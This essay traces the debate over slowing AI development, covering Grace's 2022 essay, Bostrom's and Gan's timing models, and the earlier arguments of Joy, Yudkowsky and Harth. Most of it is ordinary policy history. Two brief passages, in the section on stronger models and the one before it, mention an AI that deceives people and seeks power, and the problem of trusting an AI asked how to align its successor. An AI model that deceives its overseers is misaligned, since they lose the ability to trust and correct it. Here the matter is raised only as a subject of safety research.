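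Saving a slowdown for later makes sense only if it will still be possible then. If a late year of delay is worth ten early ones, and you can have only one or the other, a certain early year is better only if the chance of getting the late one is below 10%. If a late year is worth two early ones, the early year is better whenever that chance is below 50%. The argument for waiting therefore depends on guesses about how much more useful a late year would be for research and how likely it is to be politically possible.

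Stein-Perlman broadly agreed that time near the end is worth more, but he wasn't sure that slowing AI would be easier then. More people would understand the danger, which would help. But companies would have stronger incentives and more momentum, people outside the safety community would have more influence, and there might be more developers close to the front. It would also be too late to begin preparations that take years.

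He also warned that some ways of slowing AI now would speed it up later. If campaigners persuade companies to spend less on computing, the companies may increase their spending faster afterwards. Slowing Western developers now could make Western governments more worried about China by the time AI becomes dangerous, and so less willing to be careful. Other measures help both now and later. For example, if companies publish fewer of their methods, their rivals learn less now and will be further behind later.

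This seems a better way to choose between measures than asking whether to slow down now or later. A pause by one party alone uses up its lead, but a rule about secrecy or a register of large chip collections doesn't, and the register also makes a later halt easier to enforce. People could adopt such measures immediately and still save their main effort for the end.

### Research that takes years in sequence

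Mauricio raised an objection to his own view. Researchers have to discard bad theories and develop better ones, and each attempt may depend on what they learned from the last. If alignment needs five successive attempts and each takes two years, hiring five times as many people won't produce an answer in two years. An early year could then be very valuable because it lets researchers start the sequence.

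He answered, from what he called a very spotty understanding of the history of science, that better theories also need a lot of evidence. If that evidence can come only from advanced AI, people who start early may spend years on theories they would have dropped after one good experiment.

Stronger AI can also do some alignment research itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses a similar case in medicine. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, people who search for drugs without it today will make a difference only until it arrives, because it will then lead to far more discoveries than theirs. If alignment research is like this, an extra year of it in 2022 was worth perhaps a few weeks of work by later systems.

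One way to compare the two views is to estimate how much of the research AI can't speed up. If a fifth of it is limited by how fast people think, argue and check each other's work, a year with stronger AI can't produce more than five ordinary years of research, however fast the rest becomes. If the share is a twentieth, the limit is twenty years. Mauricio's figure of ten is reasonable only if less than about a tenth of the work is limited in this way, or if late research is better for some other reason, such as studying the right kind of system.

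Alignment research also differs from drug discovery. Researchers can test an AI-suggested drug on cells, animals and people, but if they ask an AI how to align its successor, they have to judge the answer without being sure they can trust the AI. So they may want to have done some of the theory beforehand.

### Whether stronger models help safety research

One of Grace's readers asked why anyone would expect progress on alignment before there were potentially dangerous AGIs to experiment with. Another replied that studying an AI that deceives people and seeks power doesn't tell you how to build one that doesn't. The second reader is right about the final solution, but researchers could still use a real example to test whether a proposed method detects the deception.

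By 2026 people had far stronger models, but they still disagreed about how much these had helped safety research. Gan reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues the models of 2026 make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Amodei is in a good position to know, though he also runs a company that builds such models. Gan considers his claim a reason for optimism, but doesn't think it gives regulators a number they could rely on, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

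Gan's model shows why the missing number matters. In his main scenario, the final AI system is about 57 times too dangerous to meet a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If a company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them together take at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the company can delay for another 12 before a rival catches up.

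So if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep the risk under the limit within that time. If it is somewhat more productive than that, the company can do safety research first, develop AI afterwards at the original pace, and use its spare computing power for more safety work. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

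These figures help show what the answer depends on, but they aren't evidence that a delay would work. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan also fitted the productivity of safety research to that group's judgments. With less optimistic judgments, the same year of delay would improve safety much less.

Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also separates the risk of training a new and stronger model, which developers avoid during a pause, from the risk of having existing models in use, which continues every month. A late pause gives researchers better models to study, but it also leaves more dangerous models in use and can't undo a disaster that happened before it began. How much a pause helps therefore depends heavily on whether it comes when models are advanced enough to be useful for research but still safe to study.

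### The people who would die during a delay

Delay also has a drawback that doesn't depend on any rival. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examined at length how long people alive today should want to wait, given this possibility. Grace had briefly answered a similar worry by suggesting that narrow AI might bring much of the medical progress.

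He rejected the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, and instead compared it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and has to decide whether to wait for a better surgeon.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, ageing stops and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if

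(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The enormous gain in lifespan explains most of this result. If superintelligence added only 20 years, by the same reasoning the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

But this compares launching now with never launching, which is not what most people who want a slowdown propose. Bostrom therefore added a version in which safety research reduces the risk by a certain proportion each year while people continue to die at a constant rate. Waiting makes sense as long as the added safety is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. The waiting times below come from applying these assumptions to a few cases.

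| Risk of extinction if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

People should wait longest when the danger is high and research is fairly slow. If research is very fast, they soon have what they need, and if it is very slow, waiting usually isn't worth it. He found that the best delay was typically less than ten years, but longer if people cared less about the distant future.

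Many of Bostrom's cases favour getting to AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is close to Mauricio's position, although Bostrom reached it by counting deaths. In *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) summarised Bostrom's view as being that a pause might make sense at the very end but would be risky. Bostrom warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

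The simple timing model undervalues short delays because it overstates how many people would die during them. It assumes a constant death rate that leaves people 40 years to live on average, so 2.5% of them, or about 200 million, die each year. The actual figure is 62 million, or less than 0.8%, because most people are not yet old. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and a year of research would reduce it to 18%. In the model, waiting that year roughly breaks even. With the actual number of deaths, waiting loses at most 62 million lives and saves 160 million on average, so it is clearly worthwhile. The advantage shrinks in a longer delay, as the people alive today grow older and more of them die each year.

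The main objection to Bostrom's paper is that it counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, and if their lives matter too, even a small reduction in the risk could justify a long delay. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

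He didn't claim to have answered it. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he explained that he had planned to analyse the question from the other point of view too, but left that out because the paper was already so long. In the discussion there, he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view was correct, or that it was the one he would endorse all things considered.

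Some readers were glad that Bostrom's paper put people alive today first. One argued that giving weight to more than 10^23 possible future people turns the billions alive now into a rounding error, and called this a ghastly moral stance. Others found the paper's conclusions much worse than its assumptions. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read it as mostly a case for rushing, which he called abhorrent in the circumstances. That reading fits cases where the risk is low. But someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects research to reduce it by a tenth each year could accept all of Bostrom's assumptions and still want to wait nine years.

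Another reader accepted the focus on existing people but thought Bostrom had neglected their other chances of a long life. Bostrom had acknowledged that effective anti-ageing treatments might come from ordinary medicine or weaker AI. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he wrote, it might make sense to wait fifty years to launch AGI, since most of them would live to see it. The reader complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely this was, even though it could change his answer on how long to wait from a few years to half a century.

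## Which arguments were new

Bostrom defended long delays to technology in 2003, so the question was not new in 2022. But Grace complained only that people who feared extinction from AI had neglected it. She allowed that she was describing only her own part of the community and that others studied parts of the idea under different names. She also noted that a number of people had recently come to see the neglect as a mistake.

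She was also reporting conversations and hadn't searched the literature. Differential technological development was the closest thing to slowing AI that already had a name, and in her footnote on it she links to earlier writing and says she hadn't read any of it. Her essay is therefore good evidence of what people near her said, but not of what had already been published. Even where an older text shows that an argument wasn't new, her friends may not have considered it.

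### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early case for stopping from outside the AI safety community in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, April 2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics because all three could create things that copy themselves, so a single accident might spread everywhere. He also thought robotics might produce a species that replaced humanity.

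The only realistic alternative Joy saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected two other options. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. A defensive shield against runaway nanotechnology might malfunction and attack the living world it was supposed to protect.

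His main precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which it made alone and without preconditions. Creating these weapons would take an enormous effort, but rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country would be safer if it never developed them. Grace later made a very similar point about eating sand, that a country has a reason to hold back from a technology it sees is bad for it, whatever others do. A serious weakness of the biological weapons example is that the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against them and secretly went on making them.

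Joy knew that checking for violations would be hard, and he thought it would be harder the more the forbidden work resembled legitimate work. Nuclear weapons were a fairly easy case, because military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and monitors could measure radioactivity. Companies would develop robotics for ordinary commercial reasons, so inspectors would have to examine computer networks as well as buildings. He expected people to resist the loss of privacy and trade secrets, and suggested new protections for intellectual property. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to expose violations even at great personal sacrifice.

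Joy also anticipated some of the later debate about races. He called an arms race perhaps the greatest risk, because it is very hard to end, but noted that no enemy was forcing anyone to start this one. Like Belfield in 2022, he used the Manhattan Project to show how a project can continue after the reason for it has gone. He wrote that the physicists tested the first bomb after a revised calculation put the danger of destroying the world at three in a million, which is far below any of the thresholds in Grace's games.

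The essay is much weaker as a plan for AI. Joy didn't say which AI research should stop, or whether a delay of a few years would be worthwhile if a permanent halt proved impossible. His immediate request was a much larger discussion, roughly what Grace asked for 22 years later.

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published on Extropy.org on 7 May 2000, called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already considered these issues deeply. Before he published, people had similarly told him that experts had already written about all this. He answered that knowing about a danger is no reason not to act on it.

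### Yudkowsky's deck of cards

The AI safety community's own early literature contains a proper argument against trying to stop AI. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted it for a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press book dated 2008. He classified plans by how many people have to cooperate:

- A local plan needs only one group with enough talent and money. Speeding up a good technology is usually of this kind.
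- A majoritarian plan needs most people or countries to go along with it, as a law does. He put slowing a dangerous technology here and called it difficult.
- A unanimous plan fails if anyone refuses. He thought that halting a technology altogether tends to need one, and called this impossible.

He preferred local plans because he thought raising a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than achieving global political change. Political movements take decades, and history books mostly cover the ones that had some effect. He advised people not to attempt one unless they were willing to give their whole lives to it.

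He also expected AI to improve in sharp jumps, so that the first system past some threshold might determine everyone's future. It would then be enough for one group to get that system right. But laws that restrained most builders wouldn't prevent a global catastrophe if any single builder could cause one. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where you eventually deal the ace of clubs.

Yudkowsky made much the same argument in *AGI Ruin* in 2022, so at least one person had given a reason for dismissing the idea of stopping AI. But the argument counts against relying on a halt much more than it counts against delay. If a group of dealers together deal one card a month from a shuffled deck of 52, the ace of clubs turns up after about 26 months on average. If half of them quit and the rest deal one card every two months between them, it takes about 53 months. The ace still turns up,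 but there are more than two extra years to prepare for it.

Yudkowsky distinguished slowing a technology from halting it. He recommended asking how much people can speed up or slow down each technology, and which ones they would like to see first. For example, he argued that safe AI should come before advanced nanotechnology, because it would help people deal with nanotechnology. Bigger computers, by contrast, would make AI easier to build without making it safer. This argument is a precursor of Beckstead's 2015 calculation, but Yudkowsky didn't estimate how far anyone could slow AI or what the extra time would be worth.

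He did consider one kind of waiting in detail, in which people like him would leave AI alone until others had made humans more intelligent. He thought AI would probably arrive first, and compared enhancing a human brain to inflating a bird to the size of a 747 when building the aeroplane would be easier. Someone who waited would therefore gain only in a small range of cases and might lose everything in the rest. This is a decent argument for continuing safety work, but not for letting other people's capabilities research go ahead at full speed.

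### Work under other names

By 2014 the belief that nobody can stop technology had been carefully formulated and had at least one prominent doubter. Grace quoted both from chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is that unless development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture doesn't include a date, so someone could accept it and still think that a fifty-year delay was possible.

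Bostrom also imagined a policymaker who proposes cutting funding for a field that might become dangerous. In his example, scientists protest that this is futile because someone else will do the work anyway. Grace read him as rejecting the scientists' position, and added that Dafoe had discussed similar ideas, as had Sundaram, Maas and Beard.

Her list of held-back technologies also drew on earlier work by Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance. She said that some of the inspiration came from a spreadsheet of his and from his *Paths Untaken* (2022), which is about technological restraint.

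Others had already worked on related subjects. Shulman wrote about arms control and intelligence explosions, and Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed possible responses to the risk from AGI. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues modelled an AI race.

One of Grace's readers recalled having already argued in 2020 that nobody should build an existentially risky technology until it was proven safe. The reader had found little support for this among effective altruists or on LessWrong, which is some independent evidence for Grace's description of the community.

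### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, who was working at OpenAI, challenged this picture of neglect most sharply. In a comment on Grace's essay on LessWrong, Andrew Critch had complained that it felt "fraught to even suggest" there that outsiders might recognise the danger from AI and be worth coordinating with. Kokotajlo called this a hyperbolic and unfair accusation, and wrote that the idea was completely uncontroversial and that the entire field of AI governance was founded on it.

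Critch quoted Grace's mock dialogue in his reply and said he had been in many conversations like it. In his experience, an influential minority at the core of the LessWrong community, perhaps one or two dozen people, called people in AI governance delusional or treated them that way.

Other readers had a different impression. One said that AI safety researchers in Berkeley tended to respect governance. Oliver Habryka thought people suggested coordination all the time. He said that even Yudkowsky had apparently thought for a long time that DeepMind's monopoly on AGI development was great and worth protecting, which would have meant coordinating with many outsiders.

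Kokotajlo was right that a whole field already worked with outsiders. This is a good answer to Critch but a weaker one to Grace, because a person can advise governments about AI for years without asking them to slow it down. Brundage had agreed with Grace that little work existed on slowing AI down.

Critch also suspected a taboo. lc had already said this in April, and Grace credited lc when she agreed in December. Critch's evidence was the number of votes for Wentworth's question about gain-of-function research. Habryka answered that the post Wentworth was replying to itself had about 100 points, so readers had received it quite well. Votes like these are poor evidence of a taboo, since people also vote for good questions, and Habryka thought Wentworth's was the obvious one to ask.

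### Who made each argument first

Grace mentioned Robby Bensinger and, less certainly, Critch as sources for the point that winning a race is futile if you can't make your own AI safe. For her rule about preferring robustly good actions, she cited Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Burkean Longtermism", which is partly sceptical of radical schemes to steer the far future. The table gives the earliest clear source for each main argument.

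| Argument | Earliest source | What the 2022 essays added |
|---|---|---|
| People should give up technologies that are too dangerous, including intelligent machines | Joy in Wired, 2000 | Many milder measures, such as withholding results and limiting chips |
| An arms race is a great danger even without an enemy to fear | Joy in Wired, 2000 | Grace's games, in which racing can be against a player's own interest |
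| Societies have given up powerful technologies before | Joy in Wired, 2000 | Grace's much longer list, partly inspired by Maas |
| A long delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely | Bostrom, 2003 | Reasons why even a year or two might help |
| A single defector can defeat a halt | Yudkowsky, 2006 | His guesses about how soon a rival would catch up |
| AI could reduce other dangers, so it may be better to have it first | Yudkowsky, 2006 | Little, beyond Grace's reference to Beckstead |
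| Slowing AI was close to a taboo subject | lc, April 2022 | Grace's agreement |
| People should judge political and technical work by the same standard | Harth, April 2022 | Grace's use of it as perhaps her strongest view |
| Ordinary interests and norms can restrain people without a treaty | Joy in Wired, 2000, in part | Grace's everyday examples and her use of them against the prisoner's dilemma |
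| The usual objections to slowing AI have answers | Grace, December 2022, as a collection | The collection itself |

Some of these ideas are surely older. Joy described the Acheson-Lilienthal report as a form of relinquishment, because countries would have handed their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The report led to an American proposal at the United Nations in 1946.

### The double standard before Grace

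The double standard of ambition looks like Grace's most original argument, but Harth had made a version of it eight months earlier. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* lists four approaches to preventing disaster:

1. persuading much of the field to work on safety
2. solving technical alignment
3. finding a simple specification of what people value
4. agreeing internationally to build many narrow AI systems instead of a general one

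Harth then imagined someone who is at least 99% sure that their own approach will fail, but who advises everyone to keep working on it and ignore the alternatives. He said it wasn't obvious how Yudkowsky differed from this person, though he didn't claim that the description fit him. He argued that if the chance of success in alignment is low enough, you should start to look at the alternatives, however pessimistic you are about them.

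He also quoted an example of this double standard, a comment saying that people who wanted to try policy should first win a ban on gain-of-function research, since that would be much easier. Harth asked whether one could equally demand that alignment researchers solve an easier case before attempting the hard one.

One reader thought the demand was fair because MIRI had worked the same way, studying simplified problems in the hope of learning about alignment as a whole. One such problem was "tiling agents", which concerns AI systems that build successors like themselves. Someone replied that MIRI had published this work in 2013 and that the rest of the community hadn't waited for it to succeed before starting on other things. The reader agreed that the comparison was imperfect, because solving tiling agents had at least seemed necessary for alignment, whereas nobody needs to ban gain-of-function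 research before banning AGI.

Another comment compared the effort that had gone into each problem. If a ban on AGI research is half as hard as alignment, and a ban on gain-of-function research is a tenth as hard as a ban on AGI research, then the gain-of-function ban would need 5% of the effort that alignment needs. The commenter doubted that the community had put in even that much. If so, the lack of a gain-of-function ban is very weak evidence about whether a serious attempt could succeed.

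Harth used the same reasoning before Grace did. Grace's version is broader, because she compared the community's attitudes to two whole kinds of work over about fifteen years. It is also easier to remember, which probably matters for an argument meant to change how people talk.

### Norms and answers to objections

Grace's arguments about coordination have a better claim to being new. Joy had suggested an oath for scientists and had noted that a country might give up a weapon in its own interest. One LessWrong reader had raised the idea of stigma with Yudkowsky in 2021. Grace turned scattered ideas like these into a general reply to people who said that slowing AI would require a miraculous treaty.

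In support, she also observed that countries with fairly different cultures had become cautious about many of the same technologies, which she took as evidence that ethical ideas and social pressure cross borders easily. This was only her impression, and she didn't compare the countries' laws one by one. If some of them were copying the United States, the pattern is weaker evidence of what a determined rival would do. Still, it is a useful correction to the habit of treating every country as an opponent. She complained that people expect the other side to believe whatever falsehood would make it race.

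Her other main contribution was to collect the objections in one place and argue with them. Her Twitter post announcing the essay, quoted by peterhartree, said that people had "like eighteen reasons" to dismiss the idea out of hand. The essay lists ten objections, then eight less respectable motives and habits of thought, which makes eighteen in total. The first three objections came from Alexander.

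She didn't answer the claim that faster progress might be safer or the fear of a permanent halt. She quoted Beckstead's argument in a footnote but didn't reply to it, although he had done the calculations.

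## Who changed position, and when

Most of the arguments were older than the essays, so someone who first called for slowing AI in 2023 may have privately believed in it for years. Others did change their minds. The best evidence of a person's earlier view is what they wrote before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Later recollections are weaker evidence, because by 2023 people knew which view had become popular and could easily misremember having held it early.

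| Who | Earlier position | Later position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez | Mid-2022: nearly every technical person should try to solve alignment | 5 November 2022: many should buy time instead | Their own account, before ChatGPT |
| Habryka | About mid-2022: hesitant about a draft of Grace's essay | November 2022: buying time is one of his own best options | A later recollection, then a comment made before ChatGPT |
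| Grace | September 2022: racing is often a mistake | Spring 2023: signs the pause letter | Interviews at both dates |
| Critch | About 2017: ordinary people can understand the danger | The same | Mostly later recollection |
| Shah | 2022: doubts about a draft of Grace's essay | The same doubts after she published it | His own comments |
| Alexander | August 2022: surveys the arguments and opposes open hostility to AI companies | March 2023: says he isn't against slowing AI | Statements before and after ChatGPT |
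| Yudkowsky | June 2022: doesn't expect governments to stop AI | March 2023: demands a complete shutdown | A change visible only after ChatGPT |
| Häggström | 2021: advice to drop the idea of halting AI, apparently his | March 2023: calls that advice misguided | A change visible only after ChatGPT |

### Before ChatGPT

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez changed position most clearly, writing "we've changed our mind" near the top of their November essay. They still took seriously the old objection that a slowdown might let a less careful developer build AGI first, and Larsen thought it was the strongest argument against buying time. But they believed most of the danger came from nobody having a solution to alignment. They would therefore accept a lower chance that the first developer to build AGI would use a solution, or share their values, in return for a higher chance that somebody would find a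 solution at all.

Someone who becomes more pessimistic about alignment can come to favour delay without hearing a new argument for it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance of solving alignment in time, and the winning developer has an 80% chance of using the solution. The chance of survival is then 8%. If a delay raises the chance of a solution to 15%, but the loss of careful developers lowers the chance of its use to 60%, survival rises to 9%. If researchers instead start with a 50% chance and the delay raises it to 55%, the same loss of careful developers cuts survival from 40% to 33%.

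On 16 September, about seven weeks before their essay, Michaël Trazzi published highlights from an interview with Grace as *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI, AI Expert Surveys*. In it, she questioned whether AI was an arms race, since the winner of an ordinary arms race doesn't get destroyed. She thought racing might sometimes make sense, depending on the details, but often didn't.

Grace came to favour considering a slowdown while putting the chance that AI destroys the world at about 7%. She said her main source of optimism was that the AI safety community was probably mistaken about how bad things were. At a risk of about 7%, building is the better choice in her safety-or-suicide game, so her case for considering a slowdown depends on her spreadsheet model.

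Two days after the interview, Alexander commented that *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* was only an overview and might not conflict with her view. Neither reported a change of mind, but the exchange shows that two well-known writers were already discussing the question in public more than two months before ChatGPT was released.

In her December essay, Grace wrote that arguing in person about slowing AI had "coincided with people moving toward my views". She had been having these conversations for many months, so many of them probably took place before ChatGPT was released. But she gave no names or numbers, and people who seem to agree with a friend may not have changed their minds.

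Habryka is a more useful case because he described his own reaction. In a LessWrong review of Grace's essay, he recalled reading an initial draft about a year and a half earlier and feeling very hesitant about its core strategy. LessWrong users review each year's posts about a year later, which puts the draft around the middle of 2022. If he remembered correctly, Grace may have started writing before Alexander published his August essay, although her final version answers it.

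By about 12 November 2022 he had publicly called buying time a good option for himself but a terrifying one for a crowd. His comments don't show whether he had become more favourable to the idea since reading the draft or had always thought that it suited a few careful people but would make a bad mass movement.

The September interview also contains evidence of a change among machine-learning researchers in general. Grace and her colleagues had written to half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's main conferences, and roughly 15% replied. Compared with an earlier round of the survey, more of them gave the highest possible rating to the alignment problem on three questions:

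| Question | Earlier round | 2022 round |
|---|---|---|
| How important is it? | 5% | 20% |
| How valuable is it to work on today? | 1% | 8% |
| How hard is it compared with other problems? | 9% | 26% |

Both rounds took place before ChatGPT was released, so it can't explain the difference. The respondents were probably not the same people each time, though, and researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Thinking alignment is important also doesn't mean wanting AI to slow down. Alexander's friends on the AI companies' safety teams presumably thought alignment was very important, but they still worked for those companies.

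### People who didn't change

Critch wrote that he had been saying since about 2017 that everyday people can easily understand the case for AI risk. He based this on conversations with Uber drivers, academics from other fields and people at social events, as Grace and Habryka also did. His version of the argument was that things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble. His view about public understanding is related to support for a slowdown, but a person could hold it and still doubt that slowing AI would help.

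One commenter recalled arguing in 2020 that nobody should build a dangerous technology until it is proven safe. That view was much closer to Grace's third sense of slowing AI, and Grace's essay did not change it. Like Grace, the commenter suspected that people in the community resisted the idea partly because they wanted the futuristic technology.

Shah first raised his objections about overhang and careful developers in comments on a draft of the essay. He later copied them, lightly edited, into the comments under the published version, noting that he had not reread the post in detail. He had serious doubts both times, but we can't tell from his comments whether anything Grace added after the draft would have changed his mind.

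A reader on the EA Forum agreed with Grace's individual arguments and thought the forum should feature her essay, but still slightly opposed a slowdown. The person who chose to feature it on LessWrong was broadly sceptical of existing coordination efforts, but thought the essay showed that some common objections weren't decisive. Neither became a campaigner, but Grace was mainly asking people to stop dismissing the idea without thinking about it, and by that standard she succeeded with both.

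### After ChatGPT

Alexander became much more explicit in March 2023. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he responded to a statement in which OpenAI promised to be more cautious as its systems approached AGI. He compared this promise to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

He complained that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning they use up the years researchers have left to solve alignment. Forecasters on Metaculus had recently expected superintelligence around 2043, but after OpenAI's advances they expected it in 2031. Alexander thought they had probably overreacted, but if the new forecast was right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty.

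He then considered three arguments for going fast now. Two were the familiar ones, that it would save a lead for later and avoid a sudden jump in AI's abilities. The third was that a warning shot would do more good five years before the real danger than five months before.

Alexander was sceptical of all three. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and Google, Facebook and Anthropic had then matched OpenAI's language models within months, so trying to get ahead had mostly moved everyone forward. Alignment researchers told him they already had plenty to do with existing models. One said the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. The plans also depended on companies starting to behave responsibly at exactly the right moment.

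His point about leads is a good objection to racing to gain one, but it doesn't resolve his own worry from August about careful companies losing their place. He could consistently think both that OpenAI should have gone more slowly for years and that publicly attacking it in 2022 would have been a mistake.

On 20 March, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, Scott Alexander asked people to stop citing him as an authority against slowing AI and wrote "I'm not against it". He had already called his essay an overview in September, before ChatGPT, so he was probably not reinterpreting it because it had become embarrassing. He was stating his own opinion more plainly, and may not have changed it much.

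In 2006 Yudkowsky called halting a technology impossible, and in June 2022 he still didn't expect governments to stop AI. His reported remark of July 2021 about making research "cringe" is weak evidence of what he thought in between, because he was doubting one method of slowing research and may still have wanted it slowed.

Then, in late March 2023, he demanded a complete shutdown of AI development in *Time* magazine, as The Conversation's *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher* reported. He had been close to despair a year earlier, so he need not have become more worried about AI to do this. The visible change was that he now asked the public for something he had treated as politically out of reach. He had also worried that spreading fear would alienate the top laboratories, but publishing in a large news magazine suggests that he no longer gave that much weight. He may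 have thought a shutdown had become more likely, or only that it had become worth asking for.

The best-documented reversal after ChatGPT is that of the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2023). In March 2023 he translated a passage from a 2021 Swedish book, apparently his own, and called it misguided. The passage advised readers to drop the idea of halting AI, because the incentives to continue were so strong that only the collapse of civilisation was likely to stop it. According to the passage, anyone who kept pushing the idea would be opposing the entire world, so trying to influence AI's direction made more sense. Häggström later called Bostrom's conclusions about timing abhorrent.

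This is almost exactly the older view that Grace described, from someone well outside Berkeley. The book's author wasn't confident that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, and rejected a halt for purely practical reasons. The reversal shows that a person who held this view could abandon it just by deciding that people might listen, without becoming more afraid of AI.

Grace also became more willing to ask for a particular measure. In her Hear This Idea interview, released in June 2023, she said she had signed the pause letter partly because she thought a short pause would make a substantial one more likely. She granted that a six-month pause might bring rivals closer together and speed up the race afterwards. But never asking for a pause, for fear of getting only a small one, seemed "doomy" to her. She thought people who want something far from the default should ask for roughly what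 they want instead of moving towards it in tiny steps.

She even suggested what she called a wild proposal, that the United States might slow down a lot on its own, which would give China good evidence that Americans were afraid of AI and weren't just trying to win. This differed considerably from Shulman's view that a unilateral American pause would give up a valuable lead, but she offered it only as something to explore.

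Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI from outside the AI safety community, had changed his forecast of when general-purpose AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Links For April 2023* quoted him as saying that until quite recently he had expected it to take 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 or less. He also called it "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. He did not call for a slowdown in the quoted remarks.

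### How much Grace's essay mattered

One LessWrong reviewer later wrote that the essay had gone against the prevailing narrative and helped change it. Another called it quite influential, but admitted that their review was trivial and written so that people could vote on the essay. Habryka, also a LessWrong user, thought its influence was hard to judge but guessed that it was "very" influential. Around the time it appeared, he and many others had changed strategy, and slowing AI became a much more common goal.

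Habryka's testimony is the strongest evidence because he includes himself among the people who changed strategy. But he dates the change to around the time of publication and does not say that the essay caused it. All three reviewers were also regulars on the forum where the essay had been a great success, and they were looking back after the idea had gained wide support.

He was less happy with the arguments behind that support. He had a strong presumption against stopping technology, which the danger of extinction could overcome. But the arguments that became popular were often about lost jobs, broken copyright, disinformation and damage to traditional romance, and he thought anyone who accepted these as reasons to stop AI would have to oppose a huge range of other technologies.

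He has a point about arguments for stopping AI altogether, though a person can want artists to get paid without wanting to stop anything. He also described a temptation he felt himself. He thought allying with people who had these other worries would be an easy way to slow AI, and probably a good idea, but that it is hard to stay in an alliance without starting to repeat your allies' beliefs. When he wrote, he feared public campaigning had already made it too late to discuss this sanely.

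His worry also makes Grace's influence harder to measure. A novelist who wants AI slowed because a company trained a model on her books would vote with Grace, but she may never have heard of Grace and may think extinction from AI is nonsense. A count of everyone who favoured a slowdown in 2023 would therefore include many people the essay never persuaded.

The idea had reached a general audience by 20 March 2023, when Vox published Sigal Samuel's *The case for slowing down AI*. The article, which a forum user called oldschool reposted, opens with a remark a Microsoft executive made to reporters three days after the company launched its Bing chatbot. He said that computers need to be accountable to machines, then corrected himself to say people.

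HOLO's *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race* (2023) quotes Samuel's main analogy, that investing more in safety would slow AI so that society could adapt, just as quarantine slowed the spread of COVID so that hospitals could cope. A reader can accept this analogy without fearing extinction, which probably helped the idea spread. The opening also suggests that Vox readers were ready for the argument that spring because they could now try the technology themselves.

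*Is It Time for a Pause?* (2023), written after the release of GPT-4 that March, said that slowing AI capabilities was a "much more mainstream view than it was six months ago". The writer had been talking to people in Silicon Valley and policymakers in Washington, and would ideally have paused then, because the latest models were finally good enough to teach alignment researchers a lot. Grace had given her first interview roughly six months earlier. The essays on buying time, ChatGPT, Grace's own essay, the Bing chatbot and GPT-4 all came out in between, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the shift.

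The collapse of FTX in November 2022 may also have changed some people's positions. Alexander wrote that rationalists and effective altruists were still reeling from it. He wished he had been more suspicious of a likeable founder named Sam whose company claimed to be saving the world, and said he was now in the same situation with OpenAI's Sam Altman. The collapse gave people who had trusted AI companies to slow down at the right moment a new reason to doubt such promises, unrelated to chatbots or Grace's arguments.

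Larsen and his co-authors had changed their minds by 5 November, before ChatGPT was released and Grace's essay was published, so neither can have been the reason. They might have heard Grace's arguments in her interview or in private, though Grace was not among the four people they thanked for feedback. Hinton probably changed his forecast more because of what AI systems could do than because of an essay about coordination.

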